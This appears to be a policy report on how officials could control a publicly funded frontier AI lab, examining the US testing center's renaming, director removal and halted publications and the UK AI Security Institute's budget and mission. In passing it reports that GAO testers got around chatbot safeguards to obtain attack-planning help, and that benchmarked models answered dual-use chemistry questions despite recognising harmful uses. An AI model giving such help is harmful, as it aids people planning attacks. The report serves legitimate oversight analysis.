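# Political control risks for government-funded frontier AI development

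## How governments fund and control a research lab

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build nearly all of them, and pay for the work with investors' money and revenue from customers. Some researchers and policy groups have proposed that a government fund a lab to build frontier models mainly to study and improve their safety. No such lab exists. If one opened, elected and appointed officials would decide its budget and leadership and have a say in much else. Political control means any power these officials have over what a publicly funded body studies, builds, says or publishes. The term covers both a legislature ordering a lab to publish its safety tests and a minister ordering the lab to suppress them, so separate criteria are needed to tell good uses from bad ones.

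### Why some people want a public lab

The case for public funding begins with product pressure, which is the influence that a lab's need for revenue, users and investors has on its research, safety work and release decisions. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that without public funding companies will first build whatever is easiest and most profitable. Competition between labs makes this worse. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, when one lab loosens its safety standards, the others have a market incentive to follow.

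A lab that sells nothing could, in principle, study questions that no customer will pay to have answered. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* takes this idea furthest. It calls on the US government to build models far more powerful than private firms find economical, including dangerous ones, so that researchers learn what such models can do years before anyone can afford to sell them. The best-known European version is named after CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a lab for trustworthy general-purpose AI that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. Its member countries would have ultimate control. The "CERN for AI" label covers very different plans, however. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a sceptical essay, cites a count of 14 proposals and three existing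 projects that use it, some of which would only test models. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher whose proposal appears in the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI*, would put all frontier training runs in one international facility.

Governments currently play a much smaller role. They mostly test models that companies have built, and when they fund model development, the models are mostly smaller ones. The American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes enlarging it, but even then it would cost only $67–155 million a year to run. Testing is cheap because the companies have already paid for the training. In Europe, the Centre for Future Generations points to the "AI Factories", publicly supported computing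 centres with computing investment capped at €400 million each. That would buy about 5,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, at a time when private firms were assembling clusters of more than 100,000.

A public lab may be too small and pay too little to work at all. The sceptical essay puts such a lab two to three generations behind the companies unless the companies pause. In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists reports that new PhDs at AI companies frequently earn twice the pay cap that covers most federal workers, and that senior researchers earn five times the cap or more. A Tony Blair Institute plan for a British lab, excerpted in *Tony Blair Institute AI Safety Work*, asks for an outside technical leader and special legal freedoms because a "business-as-usual public lab will fail". These remedies carry a political risk,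 because every year legislators will notice a lab that has billions in public money and exemptions from the normal rules.

### Five levers of control

Officials can act on a lab through money, appointments, conditions on outputs, secrecy and assigned missions.

Money is the most obvious means of control. Between February and June 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research in the United States, ended more than 1,800 grants and committed almost $8 billion less than in the same months of 2024. These figures come from *Department of Health and Human Services—National Institutes of Health* (2025), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress.

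Officials who can appoint and remove a lab's leaders can influence it without a budget fight. Congress has often tried to limit this control with removal protection, which allows an official to be fired only for stated causes such as misconduct. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the heads of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer and competition regulator. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court based its decision on the commission's power to write binding rules, judge cases and sue. A lab that only does research has none of those powers, so its director might still qualify for protection, but the Court did not specify which officials can still be protected.

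Governments can put conditions on what their funding produces. In January 2025, a US executive order barred the use of federal funds to "promote gender ideology" and told agencies to revise their grant conditions accordingly. In a medical grant, such a condition applies to the research topic and the published paper. An AI lab's output also includes its model's answers, so a similar condition could affect every conversation a user has with the model.

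A government can keep a lab's results secret after the lab has produced them. The strong form of this is classification, which legally restricts information to people with a government security clearance. The Federation of American Scientists expects that some staff of its proposed lab would need clearances, for example to check whether a model can leak secret data. Those staff probably could not publish the details of a leak they found. A milder form is to hold back unclassified documents. On January 21, 2025, the acting US health secretary told the department's agencies to stop issuing public documents and to send nothing to the government's official journal until a presidential appointee had approved it. NIH, one of those agencies, must by law announce its grant review meetings in that journal. It published no such notices until early March, so the hold on documents also held up grant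 money.

A lab's assigned mission determines how its capabilities are used. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University has roughly 700 staff and deep expertise in AI, but its mission is to bring new capabilities to the Defense Department, so its AI work concentrates on defence rather than on general testing of frontier models. Experts on government-sponsored labs quoted by the Federation of American Scientists say that the best sponsors set only "the what" and leave "the how" to the lab. This is good management advice but weak protection against political control, because political disputes are mostly about "the what". The federation's own plan would direct the new lab to support the current administration's AI agenda, including export promotion and export controls. A later administration could reasonably expect the lab to support a different agenda.

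### The American budget year

The US government decides a lab's funding every year, and officials can intervene at each stage of the decision.

Work on the federal budget starts more than a year before the fiscal year begins on October 1. According to the National Science Foundation's guide *Federal Budgeting and Appropriations Process*, the White House budget office gives agencies guidance on funding levels and priorities in July of the previous calendar year. Agencies draft proposals, the budget office makes the final decisions, and the president sends the request to Congress around the first Monday in February. A lab inside a department can thus lose its place in the request months before any legislator sees it, although Congress can restore the money.

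The next step is an appropriation, a legislature's grant of authority to spend public money, which in the United States usually lasts one year. Twelve subcommittees in each chamber of Congress hold hearings and write bills, the two chambers pass their versions and reconcile them, and the president signs the result. The agency can then make commitments such as grants and contracts, which budget law calls obligations, and the Treasury makes the payments as they fall due.

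Congress seldom passes its annual spending bills on time. Since fiscal year 1977 it has enacted all the regular bills by October 1 in only four years, most recently 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Gaps* (2026). In other years it has mostly relied on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that usually continues spending at about the previous year's rate. Under a stopgap, agencies generally cannot start new programs without a specific exception, and they may slow hiring, awards and long-term commitments, according to Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding*. The fiscal year that began in October 2026 is typical. In late November the House had passed three of the twelve bills and the Senate none, according to *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin. By early December the budget office had asked for exceptions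 that would fit a stopgap lasting until March 31, halfway through the fiscal year, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). For a frontier lab, whose computing costs tend to rise with each generation of models, funding at last year's rate amounts to a cut, and a contract for a new computing cluster might well count as a new program that needs an exception.

If stopgap funding also lapses, a shutdown usually follows. The Antideficiency Act forbids agencies from making commitments without an appropriation, except to protect human life or property. There have been 23 funding gaps since fiscal year 1977. Three occurred in fiscal year 2026 and lasted 120 days in total, although the longest, at 75 days, affected only the Department of Homeland Security. The lab's guards would probably keep working, and the people who protect its models from theft might too. Most experiments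 would stop unless the lab had money that Congress had made available for several years.

A lab can lose money already appropriated for it through a rescission, a law that cancels appropriated funds. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, the president may propose a rescission for policy reasons and withhold the money for 45 days while Congress is in session. If Congress does not approve the rescission within that time, the agency must release the funds, according to GAO's *Impoundment Control Act*. In July 2025, Donald Trump signed a rescission law after proposing $9.4 billion in cancellations. It was the first success of its kind since 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025).

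An administration can also withhold money that Congress has appropriated, which is called impoundment. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 permits temporary delays, but only for narrow reasons such as contingencies and efficiency savings. GAO concluded that the NIH broke the act in 2025, when it cancelled grants outright. But GAO found no violation when the Energy Department held up new awards from its advanced research agency for several months in 2017 to check them against the new president's priorities, because the department worked quickly and eventually released nearly all the money. A new administration can therefore lawfully delay a lab's funding for months, provided that the money eventually arrives.

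In a pocket rescission, the president proposes cancelling funds so late in the fiscal year that they expire before the end of the 45 days the Impoundment Control Act gives Congress to consider the proposal. The money is then lost without a vote. Trump did this with $4.9 billion of foreign aid in 2025, the first use of the tactic since 1977, and again in September 2026 with almost $1 billion, as CBS News reported in *Trump cancels nearly $1 billion in spending approved by Congress*. GAO says the act does not allow this. The Supreme Court let the 2025 cancellation go ahead without a final ruling on whether it was legal. GAO's head can sue to release withheld money, but a win would do little for a lab whose researchers have already left.

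### Multi-year money and the arithmetic of annual risk

In Britain, the Treasury uses spending reviews to set departments' spending limits for several years at once, and a department can give similar certainty to a body it funds. Parliament still votes the money annually, but a government with a majority in the House of Commons normally wins that vote, so British agencies do not face the threat of shutdowns. This protection rests more on political habit than on law, because the multi-year limits are the government's own plan and a new government can reopen them.

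An invented number shows what the difference is worth. Suppose that each annual budget carries a 15% chance of a disabling cut, one deep enough to stop the lab's main experiments. The chance of getting through one year is 0.85, and if the years are independent the chance of getting through four is 0.85 multiplied by itself four times, or 0.85<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.52. A four-year program therefore meets at least one disabling cut with probability

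1 − 0.85<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.48,

or about 48%. If the lab instead faced the same 15% risk once, at the start of a four-year settlement that then held, its risk would stay at 15%. The 15% is an assumption for the sake of illustration and nobody's estimate. With 5% a year the four-year figure is about 19%, and with 30% it is about 76%.

In practice, bad budgets tend to cluster because a hostile administration usually lasts four years. If the average annual risk stays the same, this clustering lowers the chance that a program is ever cut, but makes a second and third cut more likely after the first. A lab can sometimes survive one bad year on reserves, but three in a row would probably force it to close.

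### Five yardsticks for distortion

Cuts and interventions matter here for what they do to the lab's work. Distortion is a change in that work which outside pressure brings about, and which the lab's founding purpose and its own evidence would not have led it to make. It can appear in five places:

1. What the lab studies. Have researchers dropped a question, or taken one up, because officials wanted it?
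2. What the lab may publish. Can staff release unwelcome findings, and without an official's approval?
3. What the model says. Has anyone changed its answers to suit the views of those in office?
4. Who leads. Do directors keep their posts when they displease the people who fund them?
5. Whether the lab can refuse or stop. Can it turn down an assignment, or halt a training run or a release that it judges unsafe?

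The same measures can be applied to a commercial lab by replacing "officials" with "investors" or "customers", which allows political pressure to be compared with product pressure. They also exclude simple hardship. A government that cuts every agency's budget by 5% shrinks the lab without distorting its work, as long as the lab chooses what to give up. Cancelling one line of research because its results embarrass a minister does distort the lab's work, even though it may remove far less money. One lever can affect several measures, since the threat of a smaller budget can change what a lab studies, discourage it from publishing and make its director less willing to refuse officials.

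Some changes of direction are harder to classify, such as mission drift, an organization's gradual move away from its founding purpose. For example, a ministry might ask a safety lab for an urgent assessment of a foreign model, then for another, then for a standing team to produce them. Each request is sensible, but after five years half the staff assess foreign models, though nobody decided that they should. The Federation of American Scientists notes past complaints about such drift at existing government-sponsored labs, and the Centre for Future Generations lists lasting adherence to the founding mission among the requirements for its European lab.

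An openly legislated change of purpose differs from drift, even when it moves the lab just as far. Legislators publish a text, debate it and vote by name, so voters who dislike the result know whom to blame. Someone who cares about safety research may think the new purpose is a disaster and still accept that the legislature had the right to choose it. A sudden change by executive decision falls between the two. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) cites the US AI Safety Institute, which the government dismantled and repurposed in less than two years, too quickly to count as drift and without needing an act of Congress.

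## The US government's testing center for AI models

The US AI Safety Institute opened in 2023. By November 2026 it was on its third name, had no permanent director, and had stopped publishing its assessments of AI models. The center only tests models, but it is the closest thing the United States has to a public AI lab, and officials have already influenced it in several of the ways they could influence such a lab.

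### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department announced the institute in November 2023, days after President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI. The department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards for American industry. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute and to follow the administration's guidelines on testing. No act of Congress set up the institute or listed its duties, so a later president could reshape or close it without a vote in Congress.

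Donald Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025. A second order, whose text appears in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, directed agencies to identify any actions they had taken under Biden's order that obstructed the new policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them where the law allowed. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a new mission statement. The center kept its voluntary agreements with companies and its tests for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Lutnick also asked it to examine foreign models and to guard American companies against burdensome regulation abroad.

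The change moved the emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The testing probably changed less than the name. But opposing foreign regulation is a trade policy goal, and a testing body that pursues it has a reason not to disclose flaws in American models that a foreign regulator might cite.

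The center's third name came from Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on September 29, 2026. The order directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026) notes that the existing legal definition of AI applies to the new term for now. NIST updated its main AI page, now titled *Super intelligence*, on September 30. By mid-October the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, so the new name misdescribes most of what the center tests.

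### A flat budget and two lost directors

Congress gave the center $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The center also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology. The loan is spread over two years and brings this year's total to about $15 million, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports. The center's British counterpart has roughly six to eight times as much, depending on whether one counts the loan.

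The center's appropriation stayed level through a change of president and a change of mission, but its leadership was much less stable. In April 2026 the center hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its director. The White House made him leave four days after he started. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time, and some officials believed the dispute was why he was removed, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story that relies largely on unnamed sources.

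Chris Fall replaced Burns and resigned in July after about three months. Since then, the head of NIST has also served as acting director. Fall's resignation is weaker evidence of political control than a dismissal would be, because people leave jobs for many reasons.

Burns's removal may also discourage qualified people from applying. Most people who can test frontier models learned to do so at the companies that build them, and the government already struggles to match those companies' pay. Applicants from these companies must now also consider that a quarrel between the White House and their former employer could end the job within a week.

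### The June 2026 executive order

Trump came back to office with a hands-off policy on AI. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can carry out cyberattacks, made that policy harder to maintain. The White House planned an order on frontier models for May 2026 but postponed it (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). Trump signed it on June 2 as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

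The order gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design a way of testing models before release. The Defense Department was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic spying and code-breaking, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency. The departments had to create a classified benchmarking process, which uses standardized tests to measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". The departments also had to create a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The government and the developer then choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can fix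 weaknesses early.

The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval for new models and does not name the testing center. The Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, is only one of several officials whom the three departments must consult. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that the rejected May draft left Commerce out of the consultation. The draft also allowed the government 90 days of access, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14.

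The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security, followed the same pattern. It directs the Defense Department, through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence to write standard methods for testing AI in national security work. The memorandum is not addressed to the Commerce Secretary. It replaces a 2024 Biden memorandum that had made the institute the government's main contact for companies on voluntary model testing.

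There are reasonable arguments for these choices. The NSA knows more about cyberattacks than a civilian standards agency does, it can handle classified information, and companies can less easily train their models on a test that outsiders haven't seen. But the public learns less this way. A civilian center can share its findings with outside researchers, whereas under the order the security agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

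### The halt on publishing

In the week after the signing, administration officials told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put the order into effect. The Hindustan Times reported that these officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. In May, officials had already had an announcement taken down that said the center would test models with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

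The stated reason was the order, and the motive behind it was at least partly security. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for security to count for more in model testing. Some officials thought instead that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control, and that the order set up a new group to do work the center was already doing. Neither account involves officials trying to bury a particular embarrassing finding. When asked about it, a White House spokeswoman said that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda and work closely together.

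A pause in publishing is easier to defend if it is temporary. The order's 60-day period ended on August 1, and that month members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The center was still not publishing on November 8, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The administration may consider the order still unfinished, but no public document sets an end date for the pause.

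### Moving closer to the White House

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to a Reuters story that cited the news site The Information and was carried by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. The officials would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center six months earlier, which would be around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official said the reason was coordination, and that problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions.

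By November the Associated Press was describing a looser arrangement, in which the center's officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials. Informal arrangements are harder to oversee because they leave no published order for Congress to question or a court to review.

On October 4, Trump announced another body above the agencies, the Super Intelligence Force. It is supposed to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and to lead the government's dealings with industry, consumers and religious and public interest groups. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it. The other leaders Trump named come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. They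 report to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump named nobody from the Commerce Department.

Supporters of the move think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of the spring give them some evidence. The center seems to have tested Anthropic's newest models days before the Commerce Department imposed export controls on them, yet its results apparently had little effect on the decision, which senior White House and cabinet officials fought out among themselves. As Transformer points out, nobody in the government or the companies has a legal duty to listen to the center. An office whose leaders work near the decision-makers might at least get a hearing. Kratsios, who would be one of the center's supervisors, also told a House committee in July that it "can certainly benefit from more resources".

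Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the AI industry, which the administration has largely trusted to police itself. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to run such institutions. An official who receives a test result early can act on it early, but can also ask for milder wording before anyone else has read it. The halt on publishing makes that risk much more serious, because outside researchers can no longer test the same models and check whether the center's conclusions are too lenient.

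### What the center still does

The center still tests frontier models and works with other agencies, but the public no longer sees the results. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions, and Transformer describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. In June, OpenAI called for the center to have more resources and responsibilities. That support is some evidence of the center's competence, but a company may also prefer to be tested by a small civilian body with no legal powers rather than by the NSA.

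Some of the center's work reached the public through Scale AI, a company that builds systems for testing AI. On October 28, 2026, Scale released DualChem, the first benchmark from their February 2025 research agreement. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, such as how to carry out a particular synthesis. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models got about half of the answers right, and the best got about two thirds. More worryingly, models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use, and their willingness to answer did not match experts' judgments of the balance of risk and benefit.

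Scale chose to work on national security, and the government chose chemistry as the topic, as sponsors normally do. But Scale sells testing to governments and would like to build more such benchmarks, so it gains when tests find problems. A public body has no such interest, which is one reason to want the center to publish its own reports again.

NIST, the center's parent agency, also began a separate evaluation program in July 2026. Its first phase tests how well models perform in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026). The program does not replace the center's assessments of how dangerous a model is.

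### Congress, the midterms and the 2027 budget

Members of both parties want to write the center into law. H.R. 9363, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would do that and authorize $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Obernolte thinks the center will need closer to $100 million a year. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the exact figure. Transformer's sources instead point to a House rule that kept the bill within a $20 million ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

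The bill would not guarantee even $20 million, because an authorization only permits spending and Congress must still provide the money in a separate appropriation. A law would make the center harder to abolish and might help it recruit. But it would not protect a director from being fired or let the center publish without permission unless Congress wrote those protections into it.

Some lawmakers have considered larger changes. The bill calls for a study of moving the center out of NIST, and members have discussed putting it under the Energy, State or Defense Department, partly because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a separate bill on November 10 that would make reviews of powerful models compulsory. The NSA would carry out the reviews under rules written by the Commerce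 Department, and developers would generally have to adopt the NSA's recommendations before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This would give the government much stronger testing powers, but none of them would go to the civilian center.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Their incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and ties between the White House and industry, and a chair with subpoena power could demand the center's unpublished assessments. The elections' effect on H.R. 9363 is less clear. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new members take their seats in January 2027, someone must introduce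 it again, and its Republican sponsor will be in the minority. But the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said in June that she would have supported the $100 million.

None of this has brought the center more money so far. The House appropriations committee voted 32 to 28 for a 2027 Commerce Department and related agencies bill that would cut funding for a group of science agencies, including NIST, by 31%, according to Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026). If the cut fell evenly, the center would lose about $3 million. Mondaq expects the House and Senate to end up closer together, as they usually do.

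The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its 2027 bills on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year. Its version of the Commerce bill, summarized in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, provides $81.1 billion. The bureau that runs export controls would get $414.2 million of that, about 41 times the testing center's yearly appropriation. Under stopgap funding, the center's funding would stay at roughly its old rate. If the stopgap lasts until the end of March, the new Democratic majorities will help settle the final amount.

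### The center on the five yardsticks

The distortion is clearest in publication. Security can justify withholding the details of an attack, but the halt covered entire assessments. In covert tests, investigators from GAO, Congress's auditor, got around the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT and obtained usable help with planning attacks in less than 12 hours on each. GAO published that finding the same autumn, on November 18, but left out the prompts and methods, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). It also acknowledged that it had run too few trials to rank the platforms. The testing center could have published its assessments in the same way.

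The center does almost as badly on leadership. Burns was removed after four days in charge, too soon for anyone to judge his work, so the reason must have been something else. If the accounts of the quarrel with Anthropic are right, this was a fairly plain case of political capture, because the center's public purpose gave no reason to exclude him. The case for distortion rests on Burns's removal, since Fall's reasons for leaving are unknown.

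The evidence is mixed on whether politics has distorted what the center studies. Its researchers still test frontier models for the dangers the institute was founded to examine, and a government may reasonably ask them to start with chemistry. But Lutnick's mission statement added a trade policy task, and the June order let the NSA decide which cyber abilities matter most. These changes distort the center's work somewhat, but much less than a ban on a line of research would.

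The center has no model of its own, so the standard for judging a model's answers does not apply to it. The closest equivalent is the wording of its reports. The president changed one term in them by order in 2026, which does not alter test results.

The center has never had the power to stop a release, and the June order expressly gave no one that power. It has complied with the known instructions from within the government, taking down the May announcement and halting its reports. Scoring the center on this criterion would mostly measure how weak Biden's officials originally made the institute. A public lab would at least decide when to halt its own training runs, so the criterion will matter more for a lab than for a tester.

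Control over appointments and publication was enough for officials to do all of this, and they could act quickly because no statute prevented them. Congress kept the center's appropriation at $10 million throughout, so the harm did not come from a bad budget year, the risk that looked so important for a lab with large computing bills. A lab that Congress created by law, with a fixed term for its director and a duty to publish, would be harder to control in this way, although the Supreme Court's 2026 removal ruling makes it uncertain how much protection the fixed term would give.

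## The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute does the same job as the American center and has little more legal protection. It is a directorate inside a government department, companies voluntarily let it test their models, and no act of Parliament sets out its duties. In its first three years it worked under three prime ministers from two parties. It changed its name once, moved to another department once and kept publishing throughout.

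### From taskforce to institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million in initial funding. That November, as Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety, the government turned the research part of the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would test advanced models in four areas: abilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, harms to society, weaknesses in safeguards, and loss of human control.

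DSIT gave the institute no power over companies. The institute would not certify any model as safe or take responsibility for release decisions. DSIT argued that a public tester could work free of commercial pressure, and that only governments hold the secret knowledge needed for some national security tests. DSIT also promised to match the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money.

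After winning the July 2024 general election, Labour could have closed the institute by ministerial decision. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reports that it instead planned a law to make the institute an arm's-length body, with some independence from ministers. In June 2026, a speaker in a parliamentary debate was still asking about "the promised AI Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

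A second change came in July 2026, when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister and broke up DSIT. He moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Dunlop (2026), writing for the Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*. She wrote that such reorganizations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, and that they distract staff and leave responsibilities unclear.

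The move resembles the White House's plan to bring the American center's senior officials closer to the president. But the British government announced its move in a public fact sheet, and the institute kept publishing afterwards. A testing body can therefore keep publishing while close to the head of government, although that closeness makes it easier to silence.

### What ministers dropped in 2025

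On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same press release, Kyle said that its work "won't change".

The two statements are not quite consistent. The 2023 plan listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to test, so the institute did lose a topic. The plan never included freedom of speech, and Kyle may have mentioned it to reassure critics, especially in Washington, who associated AI safety with policing speech. eWeek, at least, saw the change as a move towards American policy.

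Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that other DSIT programs would deal with bias, including a funding competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He had also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, and had set up a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. One of the team's first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

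The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, was disappointed. Its associate director, Michael Birtwhistle, said the government seemed to be turning from safety towards national security, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) objected to the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Ian Hogarth, the AI Security Institute's chair since its founding, replied in effect that it had always worked on security. His claim has some support, since misuse and weak safeguards were two of its four original areas.

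Dropping bias from the institute's research still counts as a distortion, because nothing in its founding purpose or findings gave a reason for it. The distortion was small, and Kyle openly announced the decision, said who would take over the work and answered to a parliamentary committee for it.

### Budget and staff

DSIT's October 2025 plan gave the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). DSIT described this as enough to maintain current operations. The plan amounted to a 9% cut followed by a freeze, while DSIT's total research budget was due to grow faster than inflation.

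A frozen budget can affect findings even if no official interferes. In July 2026 the institute warned that tests run with little computing power can understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that the most informative tests may be expensive, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A tester that cannot afford those tests will tend to publish reassuring results. The government eased the problem that October by promising the institute another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

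Press comparisons with the American center disagree. Transformer gives the British institute almost six times the center's funding, and the Associated Press puts the center's budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Applying the October exchange rate to the official British figures accounts for both:

| British budget | Compared with the center's $10 million appropriation | Compared with $15 million, including this year's share of its loan |
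|---|---|---|
| £66 million (2025–26), about $89 million | 8.9 times | 5.9 times |
| £60 million (2026–27), about $80 million | 8.1 times | 5.4 times |

The ratio of six depends on both the older British budget and the loan. Eight is a better measure of regular funding because the loan is temporary. The new £120 million will widen the gap. If the government spread it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute would have about £100 million a year, 13 times the center's present appropriation.

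The AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, many of them from companies, universities and nonprofit labs. Transformer puts its total staff at more than three times the center's. Recruiting is still difficult. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that rigid promotion rules frustrate staff and that security clearance requirements can keep experts who have not lived in Britain for long out of classified discussions.

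### Has the mission drifted?

Before governments took up the term, "AI safety" mostly meant research on whether a system might act against its makers' intentions and how to prevent that. The institute's work on loss of control and alignment (getting models to pursue the goals people intend) is safety research in this older sense. Its work on cyberattacks and biological weapons mostly concerns people who misuse models.

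The institute's publications on misuse are easier to find. Besides warning about cheap tests, it compared the cyber abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of the best closed models. It found that recent open models matched closed models four to seven months older, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. A December 2025 report found that AI systems were outscoring PhD-level researchers on knowledge tests in biology and other sciences. They were also helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that had been beyond them, according to *AI Security Institute*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki.

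The institute studies abilities that could help an AI system evade human control, and how readily models take actions their developers did not intend. It also runs the Alignment Project, a group of funders that pays outside researchers to work on alignment. The project can give out up to £27 million, according to a ministerial answer republished on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* page. An earlier answer on the same site put the limit at £15 million.

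DSIT published only a single total for the institute, so the share of safety research in the older sense can only be roughly estimated. One approach is to count topics. In October 2025 Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government in the House of Lords, named four kinds of risk that the institute studies: cyber, chemical and biological, criminal misuse, and autonomous systems (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Only the last is safety research in the older sense, which gives a share of one in four.

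Estimating by spending gives a lower figure. If the institute paid the whole £27 million itself, that would be about 11% of its £240 million plan for the four years from April 2026. Other funders' contributions reduce that share, and the institute's own research on loss of control adds to it. About a quarter is a reasonable guess, but it would be wrong if staff are divided very unequally among the topics.

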